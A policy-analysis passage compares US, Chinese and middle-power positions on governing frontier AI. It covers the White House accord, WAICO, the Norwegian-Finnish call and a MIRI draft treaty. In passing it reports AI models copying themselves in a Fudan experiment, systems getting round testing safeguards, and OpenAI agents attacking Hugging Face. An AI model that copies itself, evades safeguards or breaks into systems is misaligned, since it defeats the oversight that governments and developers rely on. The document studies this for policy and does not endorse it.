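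The democratic version of this argument is probably the strongest. American voters can remove a president or senator who regulates AI badly, but not an international official. Countries also want different things from AI. Vance promised that American systems would never restrict citizens' right to free speech, while the Chinese government censors what chatbots tell their users. A single standard for "harmful" output would either be too vague to restrict anything or offend one of the two governments.

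A standard for dangerous capabilities is easier to defend, because an AI-assisted attack can cross borders. Models built in California can affect people in Britain or Kenya, who don't elect the American president. Bengio also questioned whether avoiding rules protects sovereignty, warning the Council against ceding "our collective human and national sovereignty to companies or the models they deploy". A government that signs an agreement is using its sovereignty, and it can usually withdraw later.

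The administration does not consistently apply its own principle that elected governments should decide how to regulate AI. Under that principle Canada may create an AI regulator, yet the administration asked G20 members not to set up new ones. Vance said in Paris that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The G20 request is not coercion, and a government may defend its exporters. But both positions serve American interests, and other elected governments have no reason to think they protect their own sovereignty.

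### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make an independent case against restricting AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and people and organisations adopting those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and courts have to change how they work. They therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave people time to adapt and stay in control.

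They mainly oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful models. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits, since the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. They also think effective limits would be dangerous, because if only a few companies could offer powerful models, much of the economy would rely on the same ones, and a single flaw could do widespread damage.

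They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. For example, a request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. A developer who makes the model refuse such requests will block many honest users, while a spam filter can catch the fraudulent message no matter which model or person wrote it.

This reasoning depends on AI spreading slowly, but attackers may adopt it quickly. Criminals do not need the approval and training that a hospital needs before it uses a new system. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, for instance to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. That helps only if defenders install the repairs in time, and many public services run old software. Resilience is also a poor answer to irreversible harms, such as an engineered epidemic that kills millions before a vaccine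 is ready.

Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and greater transparency, because society can't adapt to dangers it doesn't know about. Their argument counts against licences for developers or a ban on openly released models, but gives Washington little reason to reject Burnham's principle on transparency. Britain's funding for cyber defence in schools and hospitals is close to what they recommend.

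### What Washington accepts at home

A week after his General Assembly speech, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

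The one-page accord sets out four layers of control:

- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without instructions to do so.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
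- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, so two auditors could examine similar models in different ways and both approve them. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. They and Trump also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted by IANS.

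The accord covers much of Burnham's list. Its first layer resembles his principle that AI should do what people want, and its third resembles his principle of independent verification. But none of its four layers includes a duty to report incidents to a government or the public, which is the part of the British plan that other countries need most. The accord is also hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that worries about AI are a hoax, since it has company board committees supervise the danger.

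The American government also tests models itself. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to hijack than American ones. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. An executive order from around the start of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of what frontier models can do in cyberattacks.

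In August the White House finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment, but it did not publish the text. Even a voluntary review of this kind limits access to a new model until the review ends. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed the rules at the White House on 4 August, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. They had reason to be, because Vance's own government was discussing unpublished rules with the largest companies eighteen months after he had warned in Paris about rules shaped by them.

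So the administration accepts company controls, outside audits, government tests and reviews before release, as long as Americans run them. It objects more to foreign or international authority than to control itself. But it also prefers voluntary arrangements at home, and might well resist a strict domestic law for many of the reasons it gives against a treaty.

### Divisions in the administration and Congress

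Officials disagree about how far domestic control should go. Curi reports that in early September the administration was still debating a regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the G20 ministers that he opposed any new AI regulator because "a thicket of laws" already applied. In May he had reportedly persuaded the White House to call off a signing ceremony for an order on voluntary reviews, arguing that the reviews could become compulsory in practice.

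Curi also describes a contest for influence between the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office. Commerce runs the testing centre and the bureau that controls exports of advanced chips, while one source dismissed Kratsios's staff as "thinkers" without regulatory powers. A White House spokesperson called the reported rivalry "fake news". If the report is right, Britain could approach either body. Kratsios has publicly rejected global governance at least twice, but Commerce officials could compare testing methods with AISI without the United States having to accept it.

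Congress has been less hostile than the White House to domestic AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Two months later Michael Baumgartner, a Republican in the House of Representatives, introduced a bill for a temporary ban, which had not passed by February 2026, according to Common Dreams. The Senate vote is weak evidence of how senators would vote on a treaty, because many of them wanted to protect the power of their own states. Senators who distrust federal control over their states are unlikely to welcome international control. A newly elected Congress takes office in January 2027 and would deal with anything that leaders agree in Manchester.

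### Why a treaty would be hard for any president

Even a president who wanted binding international limits would need the Senate's consent. The American constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur", which means 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs substantial support from both.

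In 2012 the US Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour of the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. The convention drew heavily on an existing American law, and supporters said it would require little change at home. Many opponents still objected that it would give a UN committee influence over American families. A treaty on frontier AI would demand far more of American companies, so its opponents would have better reason to make the same argument about sovereignty.

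Presidents have other ways to make agreements. Congress can approve one by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. A president can also act alone within existing powers, but the next president can reverse the decision. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in this way in 2016. Trump took the United States out, Joe Biden brought it back in, and Trump withdrew again. A Chinese negotiator asked to accept lasting limits on AI in return for an American president's signature would have reason to doubt that the next president would keep the agreement.

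A G20 declaration avoids the problem because it isn't a treaty and therefore doesn't go to the Senate. Trump could endorse the Manchester Compact at the summit, and his successor could drop it just as easily after January 2029.

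## The Chinese case for rules made through the United Nations

China's government wants the United Nations to lead international governance of AI, so its stated position is the opposite of Washington's. Xi Jinping set out the Chinese view in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Within days, China's ambassador sent the text to the UN secretary-general with a cover letter, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023).

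The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is still the basis of Chinese policy. The ministry's longer *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) turns it into 13 points, but neither document contains a binding limit. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai a few days after the White House published its own AI plan, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

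### An equal say for every state

The argument begins with the 2023 initiative's principle that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have equal rights to develop and use AI. If AI affects every country and all have the same right to it, all should help write the rules. Nearly every state belongs to the UN, so the 2025 plan makes it "the main channel".

Many governments share the complaint behind China's position. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had taken part in none of the seven prominent non-UN initiatives on AI that it examined. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, the groups of mostly rich countries that wrote several of the early texts. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as KBC's *First global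 intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reported.

An equal vote at the United Nations gives a country such as Kenya very little control over a frontier developer. The General Assembly, where Kenya has an equal vote, can only make recommendations on a subject like this, and an American company could ignore them. The Security Council can bind states, but Kenya would not have an equal say there, because China has a veto and has not offered to give it up.

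China also objects to rules written by blocs. In its 2023 text, it opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. This objection probably doesn't apply to the G20, since China is a member and can block a text it dislikes. It might well apply to the coalition of the willing that some British officials have in mind, especially if the members agreed to restrict what they sell to non-members.

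### Development before restriction

The obvious danger for a country with few data centres and AI engineers is missing the benefits of AI. Chinese diplomats take this worry seriously, and most of the 2025 plan is about infrastructure, data, training and the use of AI in industry. One of its 13 points deals mainly with safety.

In July 2026, Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The same week, Chinese ministries published a cooperation plan whose eight areas include better access to computing power and support for open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

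Open release is important to this argument. A hospital in Lesotho can download an open Chinese model, adapt it to a local language and run it without asking permission. Chinese companies gain users and influence, so the policy is both generous and self-interested. Open release also conflicts with a strict reading of Burnham's fourth principle, on keeping AI from bad actors.

The case for putting development first is a good reason to include training and cheap computing in any agreement, but a much weaker reason to delay limits on frontier models. The hospital in Lesotho doesn't need the most capable model, and hardly any developing country has a company that could build one. Governments could restrict a dozen developers while helping a hundred countries use AI.

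### How a limit could preserve an American lead

The Chinese government may view a limit on frontier models differently. Suppose governments agreed in 2027 to cap the training compute used on any single model. This would seem at first to suit China, because American companies would have to stop at the cap while Chinese companies caught up.

That would depend on the details. If American companies had already trained models above the limit and could go on using them, Chinese companies would not be allowed to build equally capable ones. Even if no such models existed, a company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many experiments below the limit and serve far more customers. If developers needed a licence and the officials granting it relied on American or British tests, a Chinese company might have to show its best work to people it regards as rivals.

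Chinese suspicion of a frontier limit is reasonable, but much more so for some designs than for others. A limit that also covered existing models and left Chinese companies room to reach it would reduce the American lead, so the United States would then be the one to object.

### The dispute over chips

Chinese officials already regard American restrictions on technology as an attempt to hold China back. The Trump administration put the Chinese technology company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them in 2022. Both administrations cited national security. According to InfoCom, Nvidia told investors that it was in effect shut out of China's data-centre computing market by the end of its 2026 financial year.

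The 2023 initiative opposes disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Xi returned to the subject in Shanghai in July 2026, speaking against stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others.

The United States replies that the same chips can train a medical model and a military one, and that no government has to supply a rival's armed forces. This is a serious point, and China is itself inconsistent about export controls. In October 2025 it announced sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need, then suspended them for a year under a truce with Trump.

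Export controls and agreements can coexist. During the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, but Washington and Moscow still signed treaties on nuclear weapons. The chip controls do, however, make one kind of AI agreement, a limit on training compute, harder to reach. Chinese leaders would have to accept a limit on computing from the country that already restricts their access to chips. The agreement would also require some count of the chips in Chinese data centres, and a company that had bought smuggled Nvidia chips would have good reason to hide them.

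Washington could also offer to relax the controls further in exchange for limits or inspections. Trump showed that they were negotiable in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Such an offer may be losing value, though. Nvidia told investors that its exclusion from China had helped competitors gain more customers and developers, and at the Shanghai conference Huawei showed a system that links many of its own chips to train large models.

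Britain cannot itself trade relief from chip controls for Chinese commitments, because the controls that matter most are American. Burnham's four principles do not mention chips. If Beijing made relief a condition of any firm commitment, Britain, as an honest broker, could only pass the demand on to Washington.

### The two UN bodies

China backs two new UN bodies, neither of which can make rules. The UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025) sets out how they work. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote, so none of the United States, Britain and China formally opposed it. China's action plan had endorsed both bodies a month earlier.

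The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and publish a yearly report meant to inform policy without recommending any. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Both are limited to non-military AI.

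In February 2026, 117 countries, including China and many American allies, voted in the General Assembly to appoint the panel's members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. In 2024 the Assembly had adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and each country had supported the other's. The American administration changed between those votes, though the subject remained much the same.

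The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, summarised in the United Nations' *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). The panel's members promise to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism, and they describe the potential benefits of AI as enormous. The Dialogue held its first session the same month, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. He is scathing about the UN's record on AI so far. He says these initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

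A scientific panel can give governments the shared account of the dangers they would need before agreeing on limits. But China has had three years to propose a binding rule for frontier developers through the UN, and its two main policy documents contain no such rule. This leaves a gap in the Chinese case. A government that simply wanted to slow Western rule-making could support the same two bodies just as enthusiastically.

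### The organization in Shanghai

China has meanwhile set up its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, when he called the governance of AI fragmented, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement that creates it. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

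Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 9 November that WAICO had 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and none belongs to the European Union. The five G20 members are China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. India, which hosted the last AI summit, is not on the list.

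The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and the Russian government accepted it later that month, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement came into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. Without a third ratification, the organization does not yet legally exist.

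According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. Its members will match countries that need AI with those that supply it, train people, encourage open-source development, and coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting a developer or restricting what it may build.

A Council of all members will make decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. Two thirds of the members must be present. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could then be enough, fewer than half of the membership. China therefore has no formal veto in the organization it founded, although it will have considerable informal influence as the host and the largest AI power among the members.

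Members will pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals, provided the money doesn't distort the organization's purposes. An AI company could help fund a body that coordinates AI standards, and the Council would have to judge whether the company expected anything in return.

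SESEC asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards, and compares its pattern to that of the Belt and Road. Adoption of Chinese standards is easy to imagine, since a ministry that has trained its staff in Shanghai and runs its services on Chinese models would probably find Chinese technical standards convenient too. But any state may apply to join, and poorer countries have had few better offers. Magliveras thinks the founders aren't much concerned with Western states.

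For Britain, WAICO is mainly a sign that China has another forum for AI rules. Magliveras suggests that the Council could adopt binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. If it did, five G20 members might come to Manchester with commitments already made in Shanghai. So far, though, the organization's priorities are training and trade, and it has no programme on frontier safety that would compete directly with Burnham's.

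### Controls on AI inside China

China regulates AI at home much more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

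Newer rules cover chatbots that imitate a human companion. The regulator's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to bring in a member of staff if a user threatened suicide.

These rules show that the Chinese government is willing to burden its own companies, which counts against the claim that it cares only about catching up. But they have little to do with the dangers that AISI described to Burnham. Much of the security assessment is about politically forbidden content. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a system that a laboratory used internally to design its successor.

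Chinese officials do recognise that danger in less binding texts. The 2023 initiative asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Xi repeated the point in July 2026. A national committee on cybersecurity standards published a second version of its AI safety framework in September 2025. It covers loss of control and the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but companies don't have to follow it.

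Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In March 2024 he met Yoshua Bengio and other researchers in Beijing, where they called for red lines, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai then tested whether existing models could copy themselves. Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in December 2024 that a model from Meta succeeded in half of the trials and one from Alibaba in 90%. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the necessary tools, so the experiment measured ability, not any tendency to escape. It is still striking that Chinese scientists published this about a leading Chinese model. Self-copying is also one of the dangers in the Seoul ministers'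 statement, which China did not sign.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments under which they are to test their models for dangerous behaviour. As with the American accord, the companies largely decide for themselves whether they have done enough.

### What China has been willing to accept

Critics say that China supports principles that require no sacrifice from it and resists outside inspection. The two policy documents partly support this criticism. The 2023 text calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but does not say who would do the reviewing. Both documents stress respect for national sovereignty, which a Chinese official could cite to turn away a foreign inspector.

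China's defenders answer that it has signed texts the United States refused to sign, such as the Paris statement of 2025, and has voted for a UN panel that the United States tried to stop. Taking part has some value, but the Paris statement obliged China to do very little, and the panel can't enter a Chinese laboratory. The defenders would have a better case if China had accepted an inconvenient rule. Its domestic rules come closest, but the inspectors for those rules work for the Chinese state.

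Although their speeches differ more, China and the United States both accept checks on their companies as long as their own people run the checks. Neither has offered to let foreigners examine an unreleased model. They disagree about international bodies that only discuss AI, which China welcomes and the United States objects to.

These Chinese documents all predate the Manchester Compact, so they can only suggest how Beijing might respond to it. Burnham's first principle, human control, is close to wording that China proposed. His promise of AI for science and medicine would fit easily into the 2025 plan, although Chinese negotiators would probably also ask for money and training for poorer countries. The plan partly addresses transparency by calling for states to share information about safety risks and develop emergency responses, but it does not require companies to tell the public about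 an incident.

Independent verification would be the hardest of the four to agree on. One possible opening is that the 2025 plan encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under such a scheme, a Chinese laboratory and AISI could run the same tests on the same model and compare the results, and each government might eventually accept the other's findings. They could begin with Chinese models that anyone can download, because AISI needs no one's permission to test those. AISI would still be unable to test the models that Chinese companies keep to themselves.

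## The case for binding limits, with or without the great powers

Companies and governments can drop a voluntary principle as soon as it conflicts with their interests. Countries without a frontier developer have the most reason to worry about this, because their banks and hospitals are exposed to models whose developers they cannot regulate. On 21 September 2026, the day before Burnham's speech to the General Assembly, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement on behalf of a group made up mostly of such countries.

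### The Norwegian-Finnish statement

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, had explained his motive a few days earlier. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he argued that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, then collected signatures for *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Stubb's office published.

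The leaders insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They point to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems. They then make three requests:

- Companies should develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
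- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The original list has 22 names, but two are Finnish (Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo), and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries, the figure Stubb's office gave in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Enikos.gr wrote of 22 countries, apparently counting each name as a country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 in a version the Dutch government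 released a day later. The statement was open to new signatures, so another country may have joined by then.

Five of the 20 signatories belong to the G20: Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Türkiye. Singapore, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

The word "binding" does not appear in the text, although the Journal described the measures that way. The leaders asked companies to make testing "mandatory", so a developer could make it compulsory in its own protocol and then rewrite the protocol. To make the tests legally binding, governments would have to pass laws or sign a treaty, and the leaders promised neither. They also set no capability thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The proposed institution could call a meeting when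 a model crossed a threshold, but the leaders did not suggest that it could stop the model.

The statement is still firmer than Burnham's four principles in two respects. It calls for tests before release, while Burnham says only that experts "can" check, and it raises the possibility of a permanent international body. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and would like it to be part of the UN. But according to enikos.gr, he wanted to leave the UN link open so that nobody would reject the body merely because of it. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general welcomed the initiative.

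Some campaigners thought the leaders had asked for too little. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against computer hacking, and to threaten executives with prison (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). His concern about speed is reasonable, but these laws mostly punish harm after it has happened, so they would be little use against a model that did irreversible damage the first time it escaped.

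### Why Britain did not sign

The British government wanted international cooperation but worried that signing formal agreements at this stage might alienate the White House, according to an anonymous person familiar with its thinking cited by the Armenian news site Mitk.am. Before his first meeting with Trump, Burnham said he was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more guardrails, and that he wanted to assure Trump of this, Nation.Cymru reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

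Britain risked losing AISI's access to American models if it signed the statement. But Darren Jones, the former minister who drew attention to that access, thought Britain should sign anyway and then offer to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply the statement. He called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and thought a deal on mandatory testing was possible, since Britain and the United States already test models voluntarily before release.

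Staying out did not protect AISI's access for long, if at all. In the same week, Mitk.am reported that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers confirmed they posed no threat to American systems. Washington might have been stricter if Burnham had signed, but nobody outside the two governments can know.

Burnham told the General Assembly that his G20 plan would "bring together welcome initiatives from others", including Norway's, LBC reported. Støre had hoped that Britain's G20 presidency would take up the work. Since then Britain has made separate arrangements with two signatories of the September statement, covering some of the same subjects. It agreed with Canada to work on compatible security standards, share information and explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI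 Security Partnership* (2026). On 12 November a British and a Norwegian minister promised closer cooperation on testing, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain probably objected to the politics of the September statement, since it has accepted much of the substance.

### How a coalition could work

The signatories could start without the United States and China. The 20 countries and the European Union could pass matching laws that ban the sale of a frontier model on their territory until it passes an agreed test. They could run the test once and all accept the result. Developers would have a reason to comply, since they would face one review instead of more than 20. Kenya would get an expert assessment that it could not produce alone, which would be a reason to join. Members could also penalize staying out, for example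 by refusing to buy AI for their public services from companies that had not taken the test.

Canada has been the most active advocate of such groups. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports a speech in which Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI. Three days before the Norwegian-Finnish launch, Solomon brought together ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety.

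Much of the research on middle powers is about building AI, which would give them more bargaining power but would not in itself limit anything. According to a memo published by Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies can adopt foreign frontier models and risk being cut off, or hold back and fall behind economically and militarily. The memo recommends that these "bridge powers" instead pool computing, energy, talent and data to develop competitive models together. An Oxford report, *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), adds that they should specialise in reliable AI, because valuable industries will not deploy systems they cannot trust.

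The partners would start far behind. American cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If the partnership caught up, it would become another frontier developer, with its own reasons to resist limits.

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI propose that middle powers ban such development among themselves and use trade restrictions to put pressure on countries that refuse to join. The pressure would grow as more countries joined, so it would be weakest at the beginning, when the first members would also be most exposed to retaliation.

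France has assembled a looser coalition. On 9 November 2026, six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed the Paris Call, published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation.

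OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, so some American companies were willing to accept terms that their government was not. The American treasury secretary joined the discussions but did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or China, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. It contains no shared limit on risk, so a developer could publish an alarming test result in the correct format and release the model anyway.

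### The call for red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that nobody may permit, whatever the benefits. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* quotes the signatories' call for "clear and verifiable" prohibitions. They also wanted robust enforcement and set a deadline of the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any red lines.

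The campaign did not endorse specific red lines, but CoinGeek listed examples from the campaign's website. Governments might ban letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, using AI for mass surveillance, or releasing uncontrolled cyber agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Prohibitions have some advantages over a general duty to manage risk. A regulator doesn't have to weigh harms and benefits in each case, and a company cannot argue that its product is useful enough to deserve an exception. Rivals may also find it easier to renounce a few things that neither wants than to agree on how to develop everything else. Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions suggests that the two countries could agree on at least the nuclear example.

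But the examples are much less clear than the phrase "red line" suggests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which sounds like the cyber example, but OpenAI could reply that it was testing the agents and never released them, and that a company hosting AI models is not critical infrastructure. Self-copying is also hard to define, because models get better at it gradually and there is no obvious point at which to forbid further improvement. Negotiators would need a technical standard for each prohibition, and they would have the same arguments over definitions that red lines were supposed to avoid.

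The organisers also emphasised the loss of human control rather than human extinction, because they expected the word "extinction" to put off most heads of state. This made the call easier to sign, but it left governments to decide how much control they must lose before they act.

### A draft treaty

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a far more precise proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the text of a treaty with commentary. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms humans at most mental work, and they think it could kill everyone if developers build it too soon. Their treaty would therefore halt progress towards it until developers know how to control it.

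The main rule would bar anyone from using more than 10²⁴ FLOP of compute to train a model. Post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches an existing model to reason or follow instructions, would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. Without that second limit, companies could keep making their current models more capable.

Developers would have to report each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new international technical body, along with the training code and an estimate of the compute. The body could refuse permission or monitor the run. Training below 10²² FLOP would remain exempt from these requirements.

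These limits are very strict. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's ceiling. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the treaty would forbid training it the same way again. People could keep using existing AI services. The technical body could tighten the thresholds, since better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute.

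The chip rules are meant to stop secret training. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025. A cluster of that size, running at half its theoretical speed, would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The rule would therefore make a forbidden run impractical on undeclared hardware, but a small laboratory could still do a run in the monitored range without telling anyone. The parties would also monitor chip factories so that new chips went only to declared facilities.

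The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. The ban would cover much of what AISI fears from AI systems that improve their successors, but it is a drastic restriction on science. Governments would have to decide which ideas computer scientists are allowed to investigate, and a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may also make a dangerous one cheaper.

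Enforcement would normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, and sooner in an emergency, a party could sabotage an offender's AI development, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by force. These measures would also apply to states outside the treaty.

This clause is the weakest part of the proposal as a plan for middle powers. Nobody could safely bomb a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, because the United States and China have nuclear weapons. The threat would be credible only against smaller states, and mainly if Washington and Beijing made it together. Scher and his colleagues propose a coalition led by those two governments, but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

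The limits would also revive the Chinese worry about preserving an American lead, since existing models would stay in use. The monitoring would partly offset this because it would cover far more chips in the United States than in China.

### Calls for a slower pace from inside the industry

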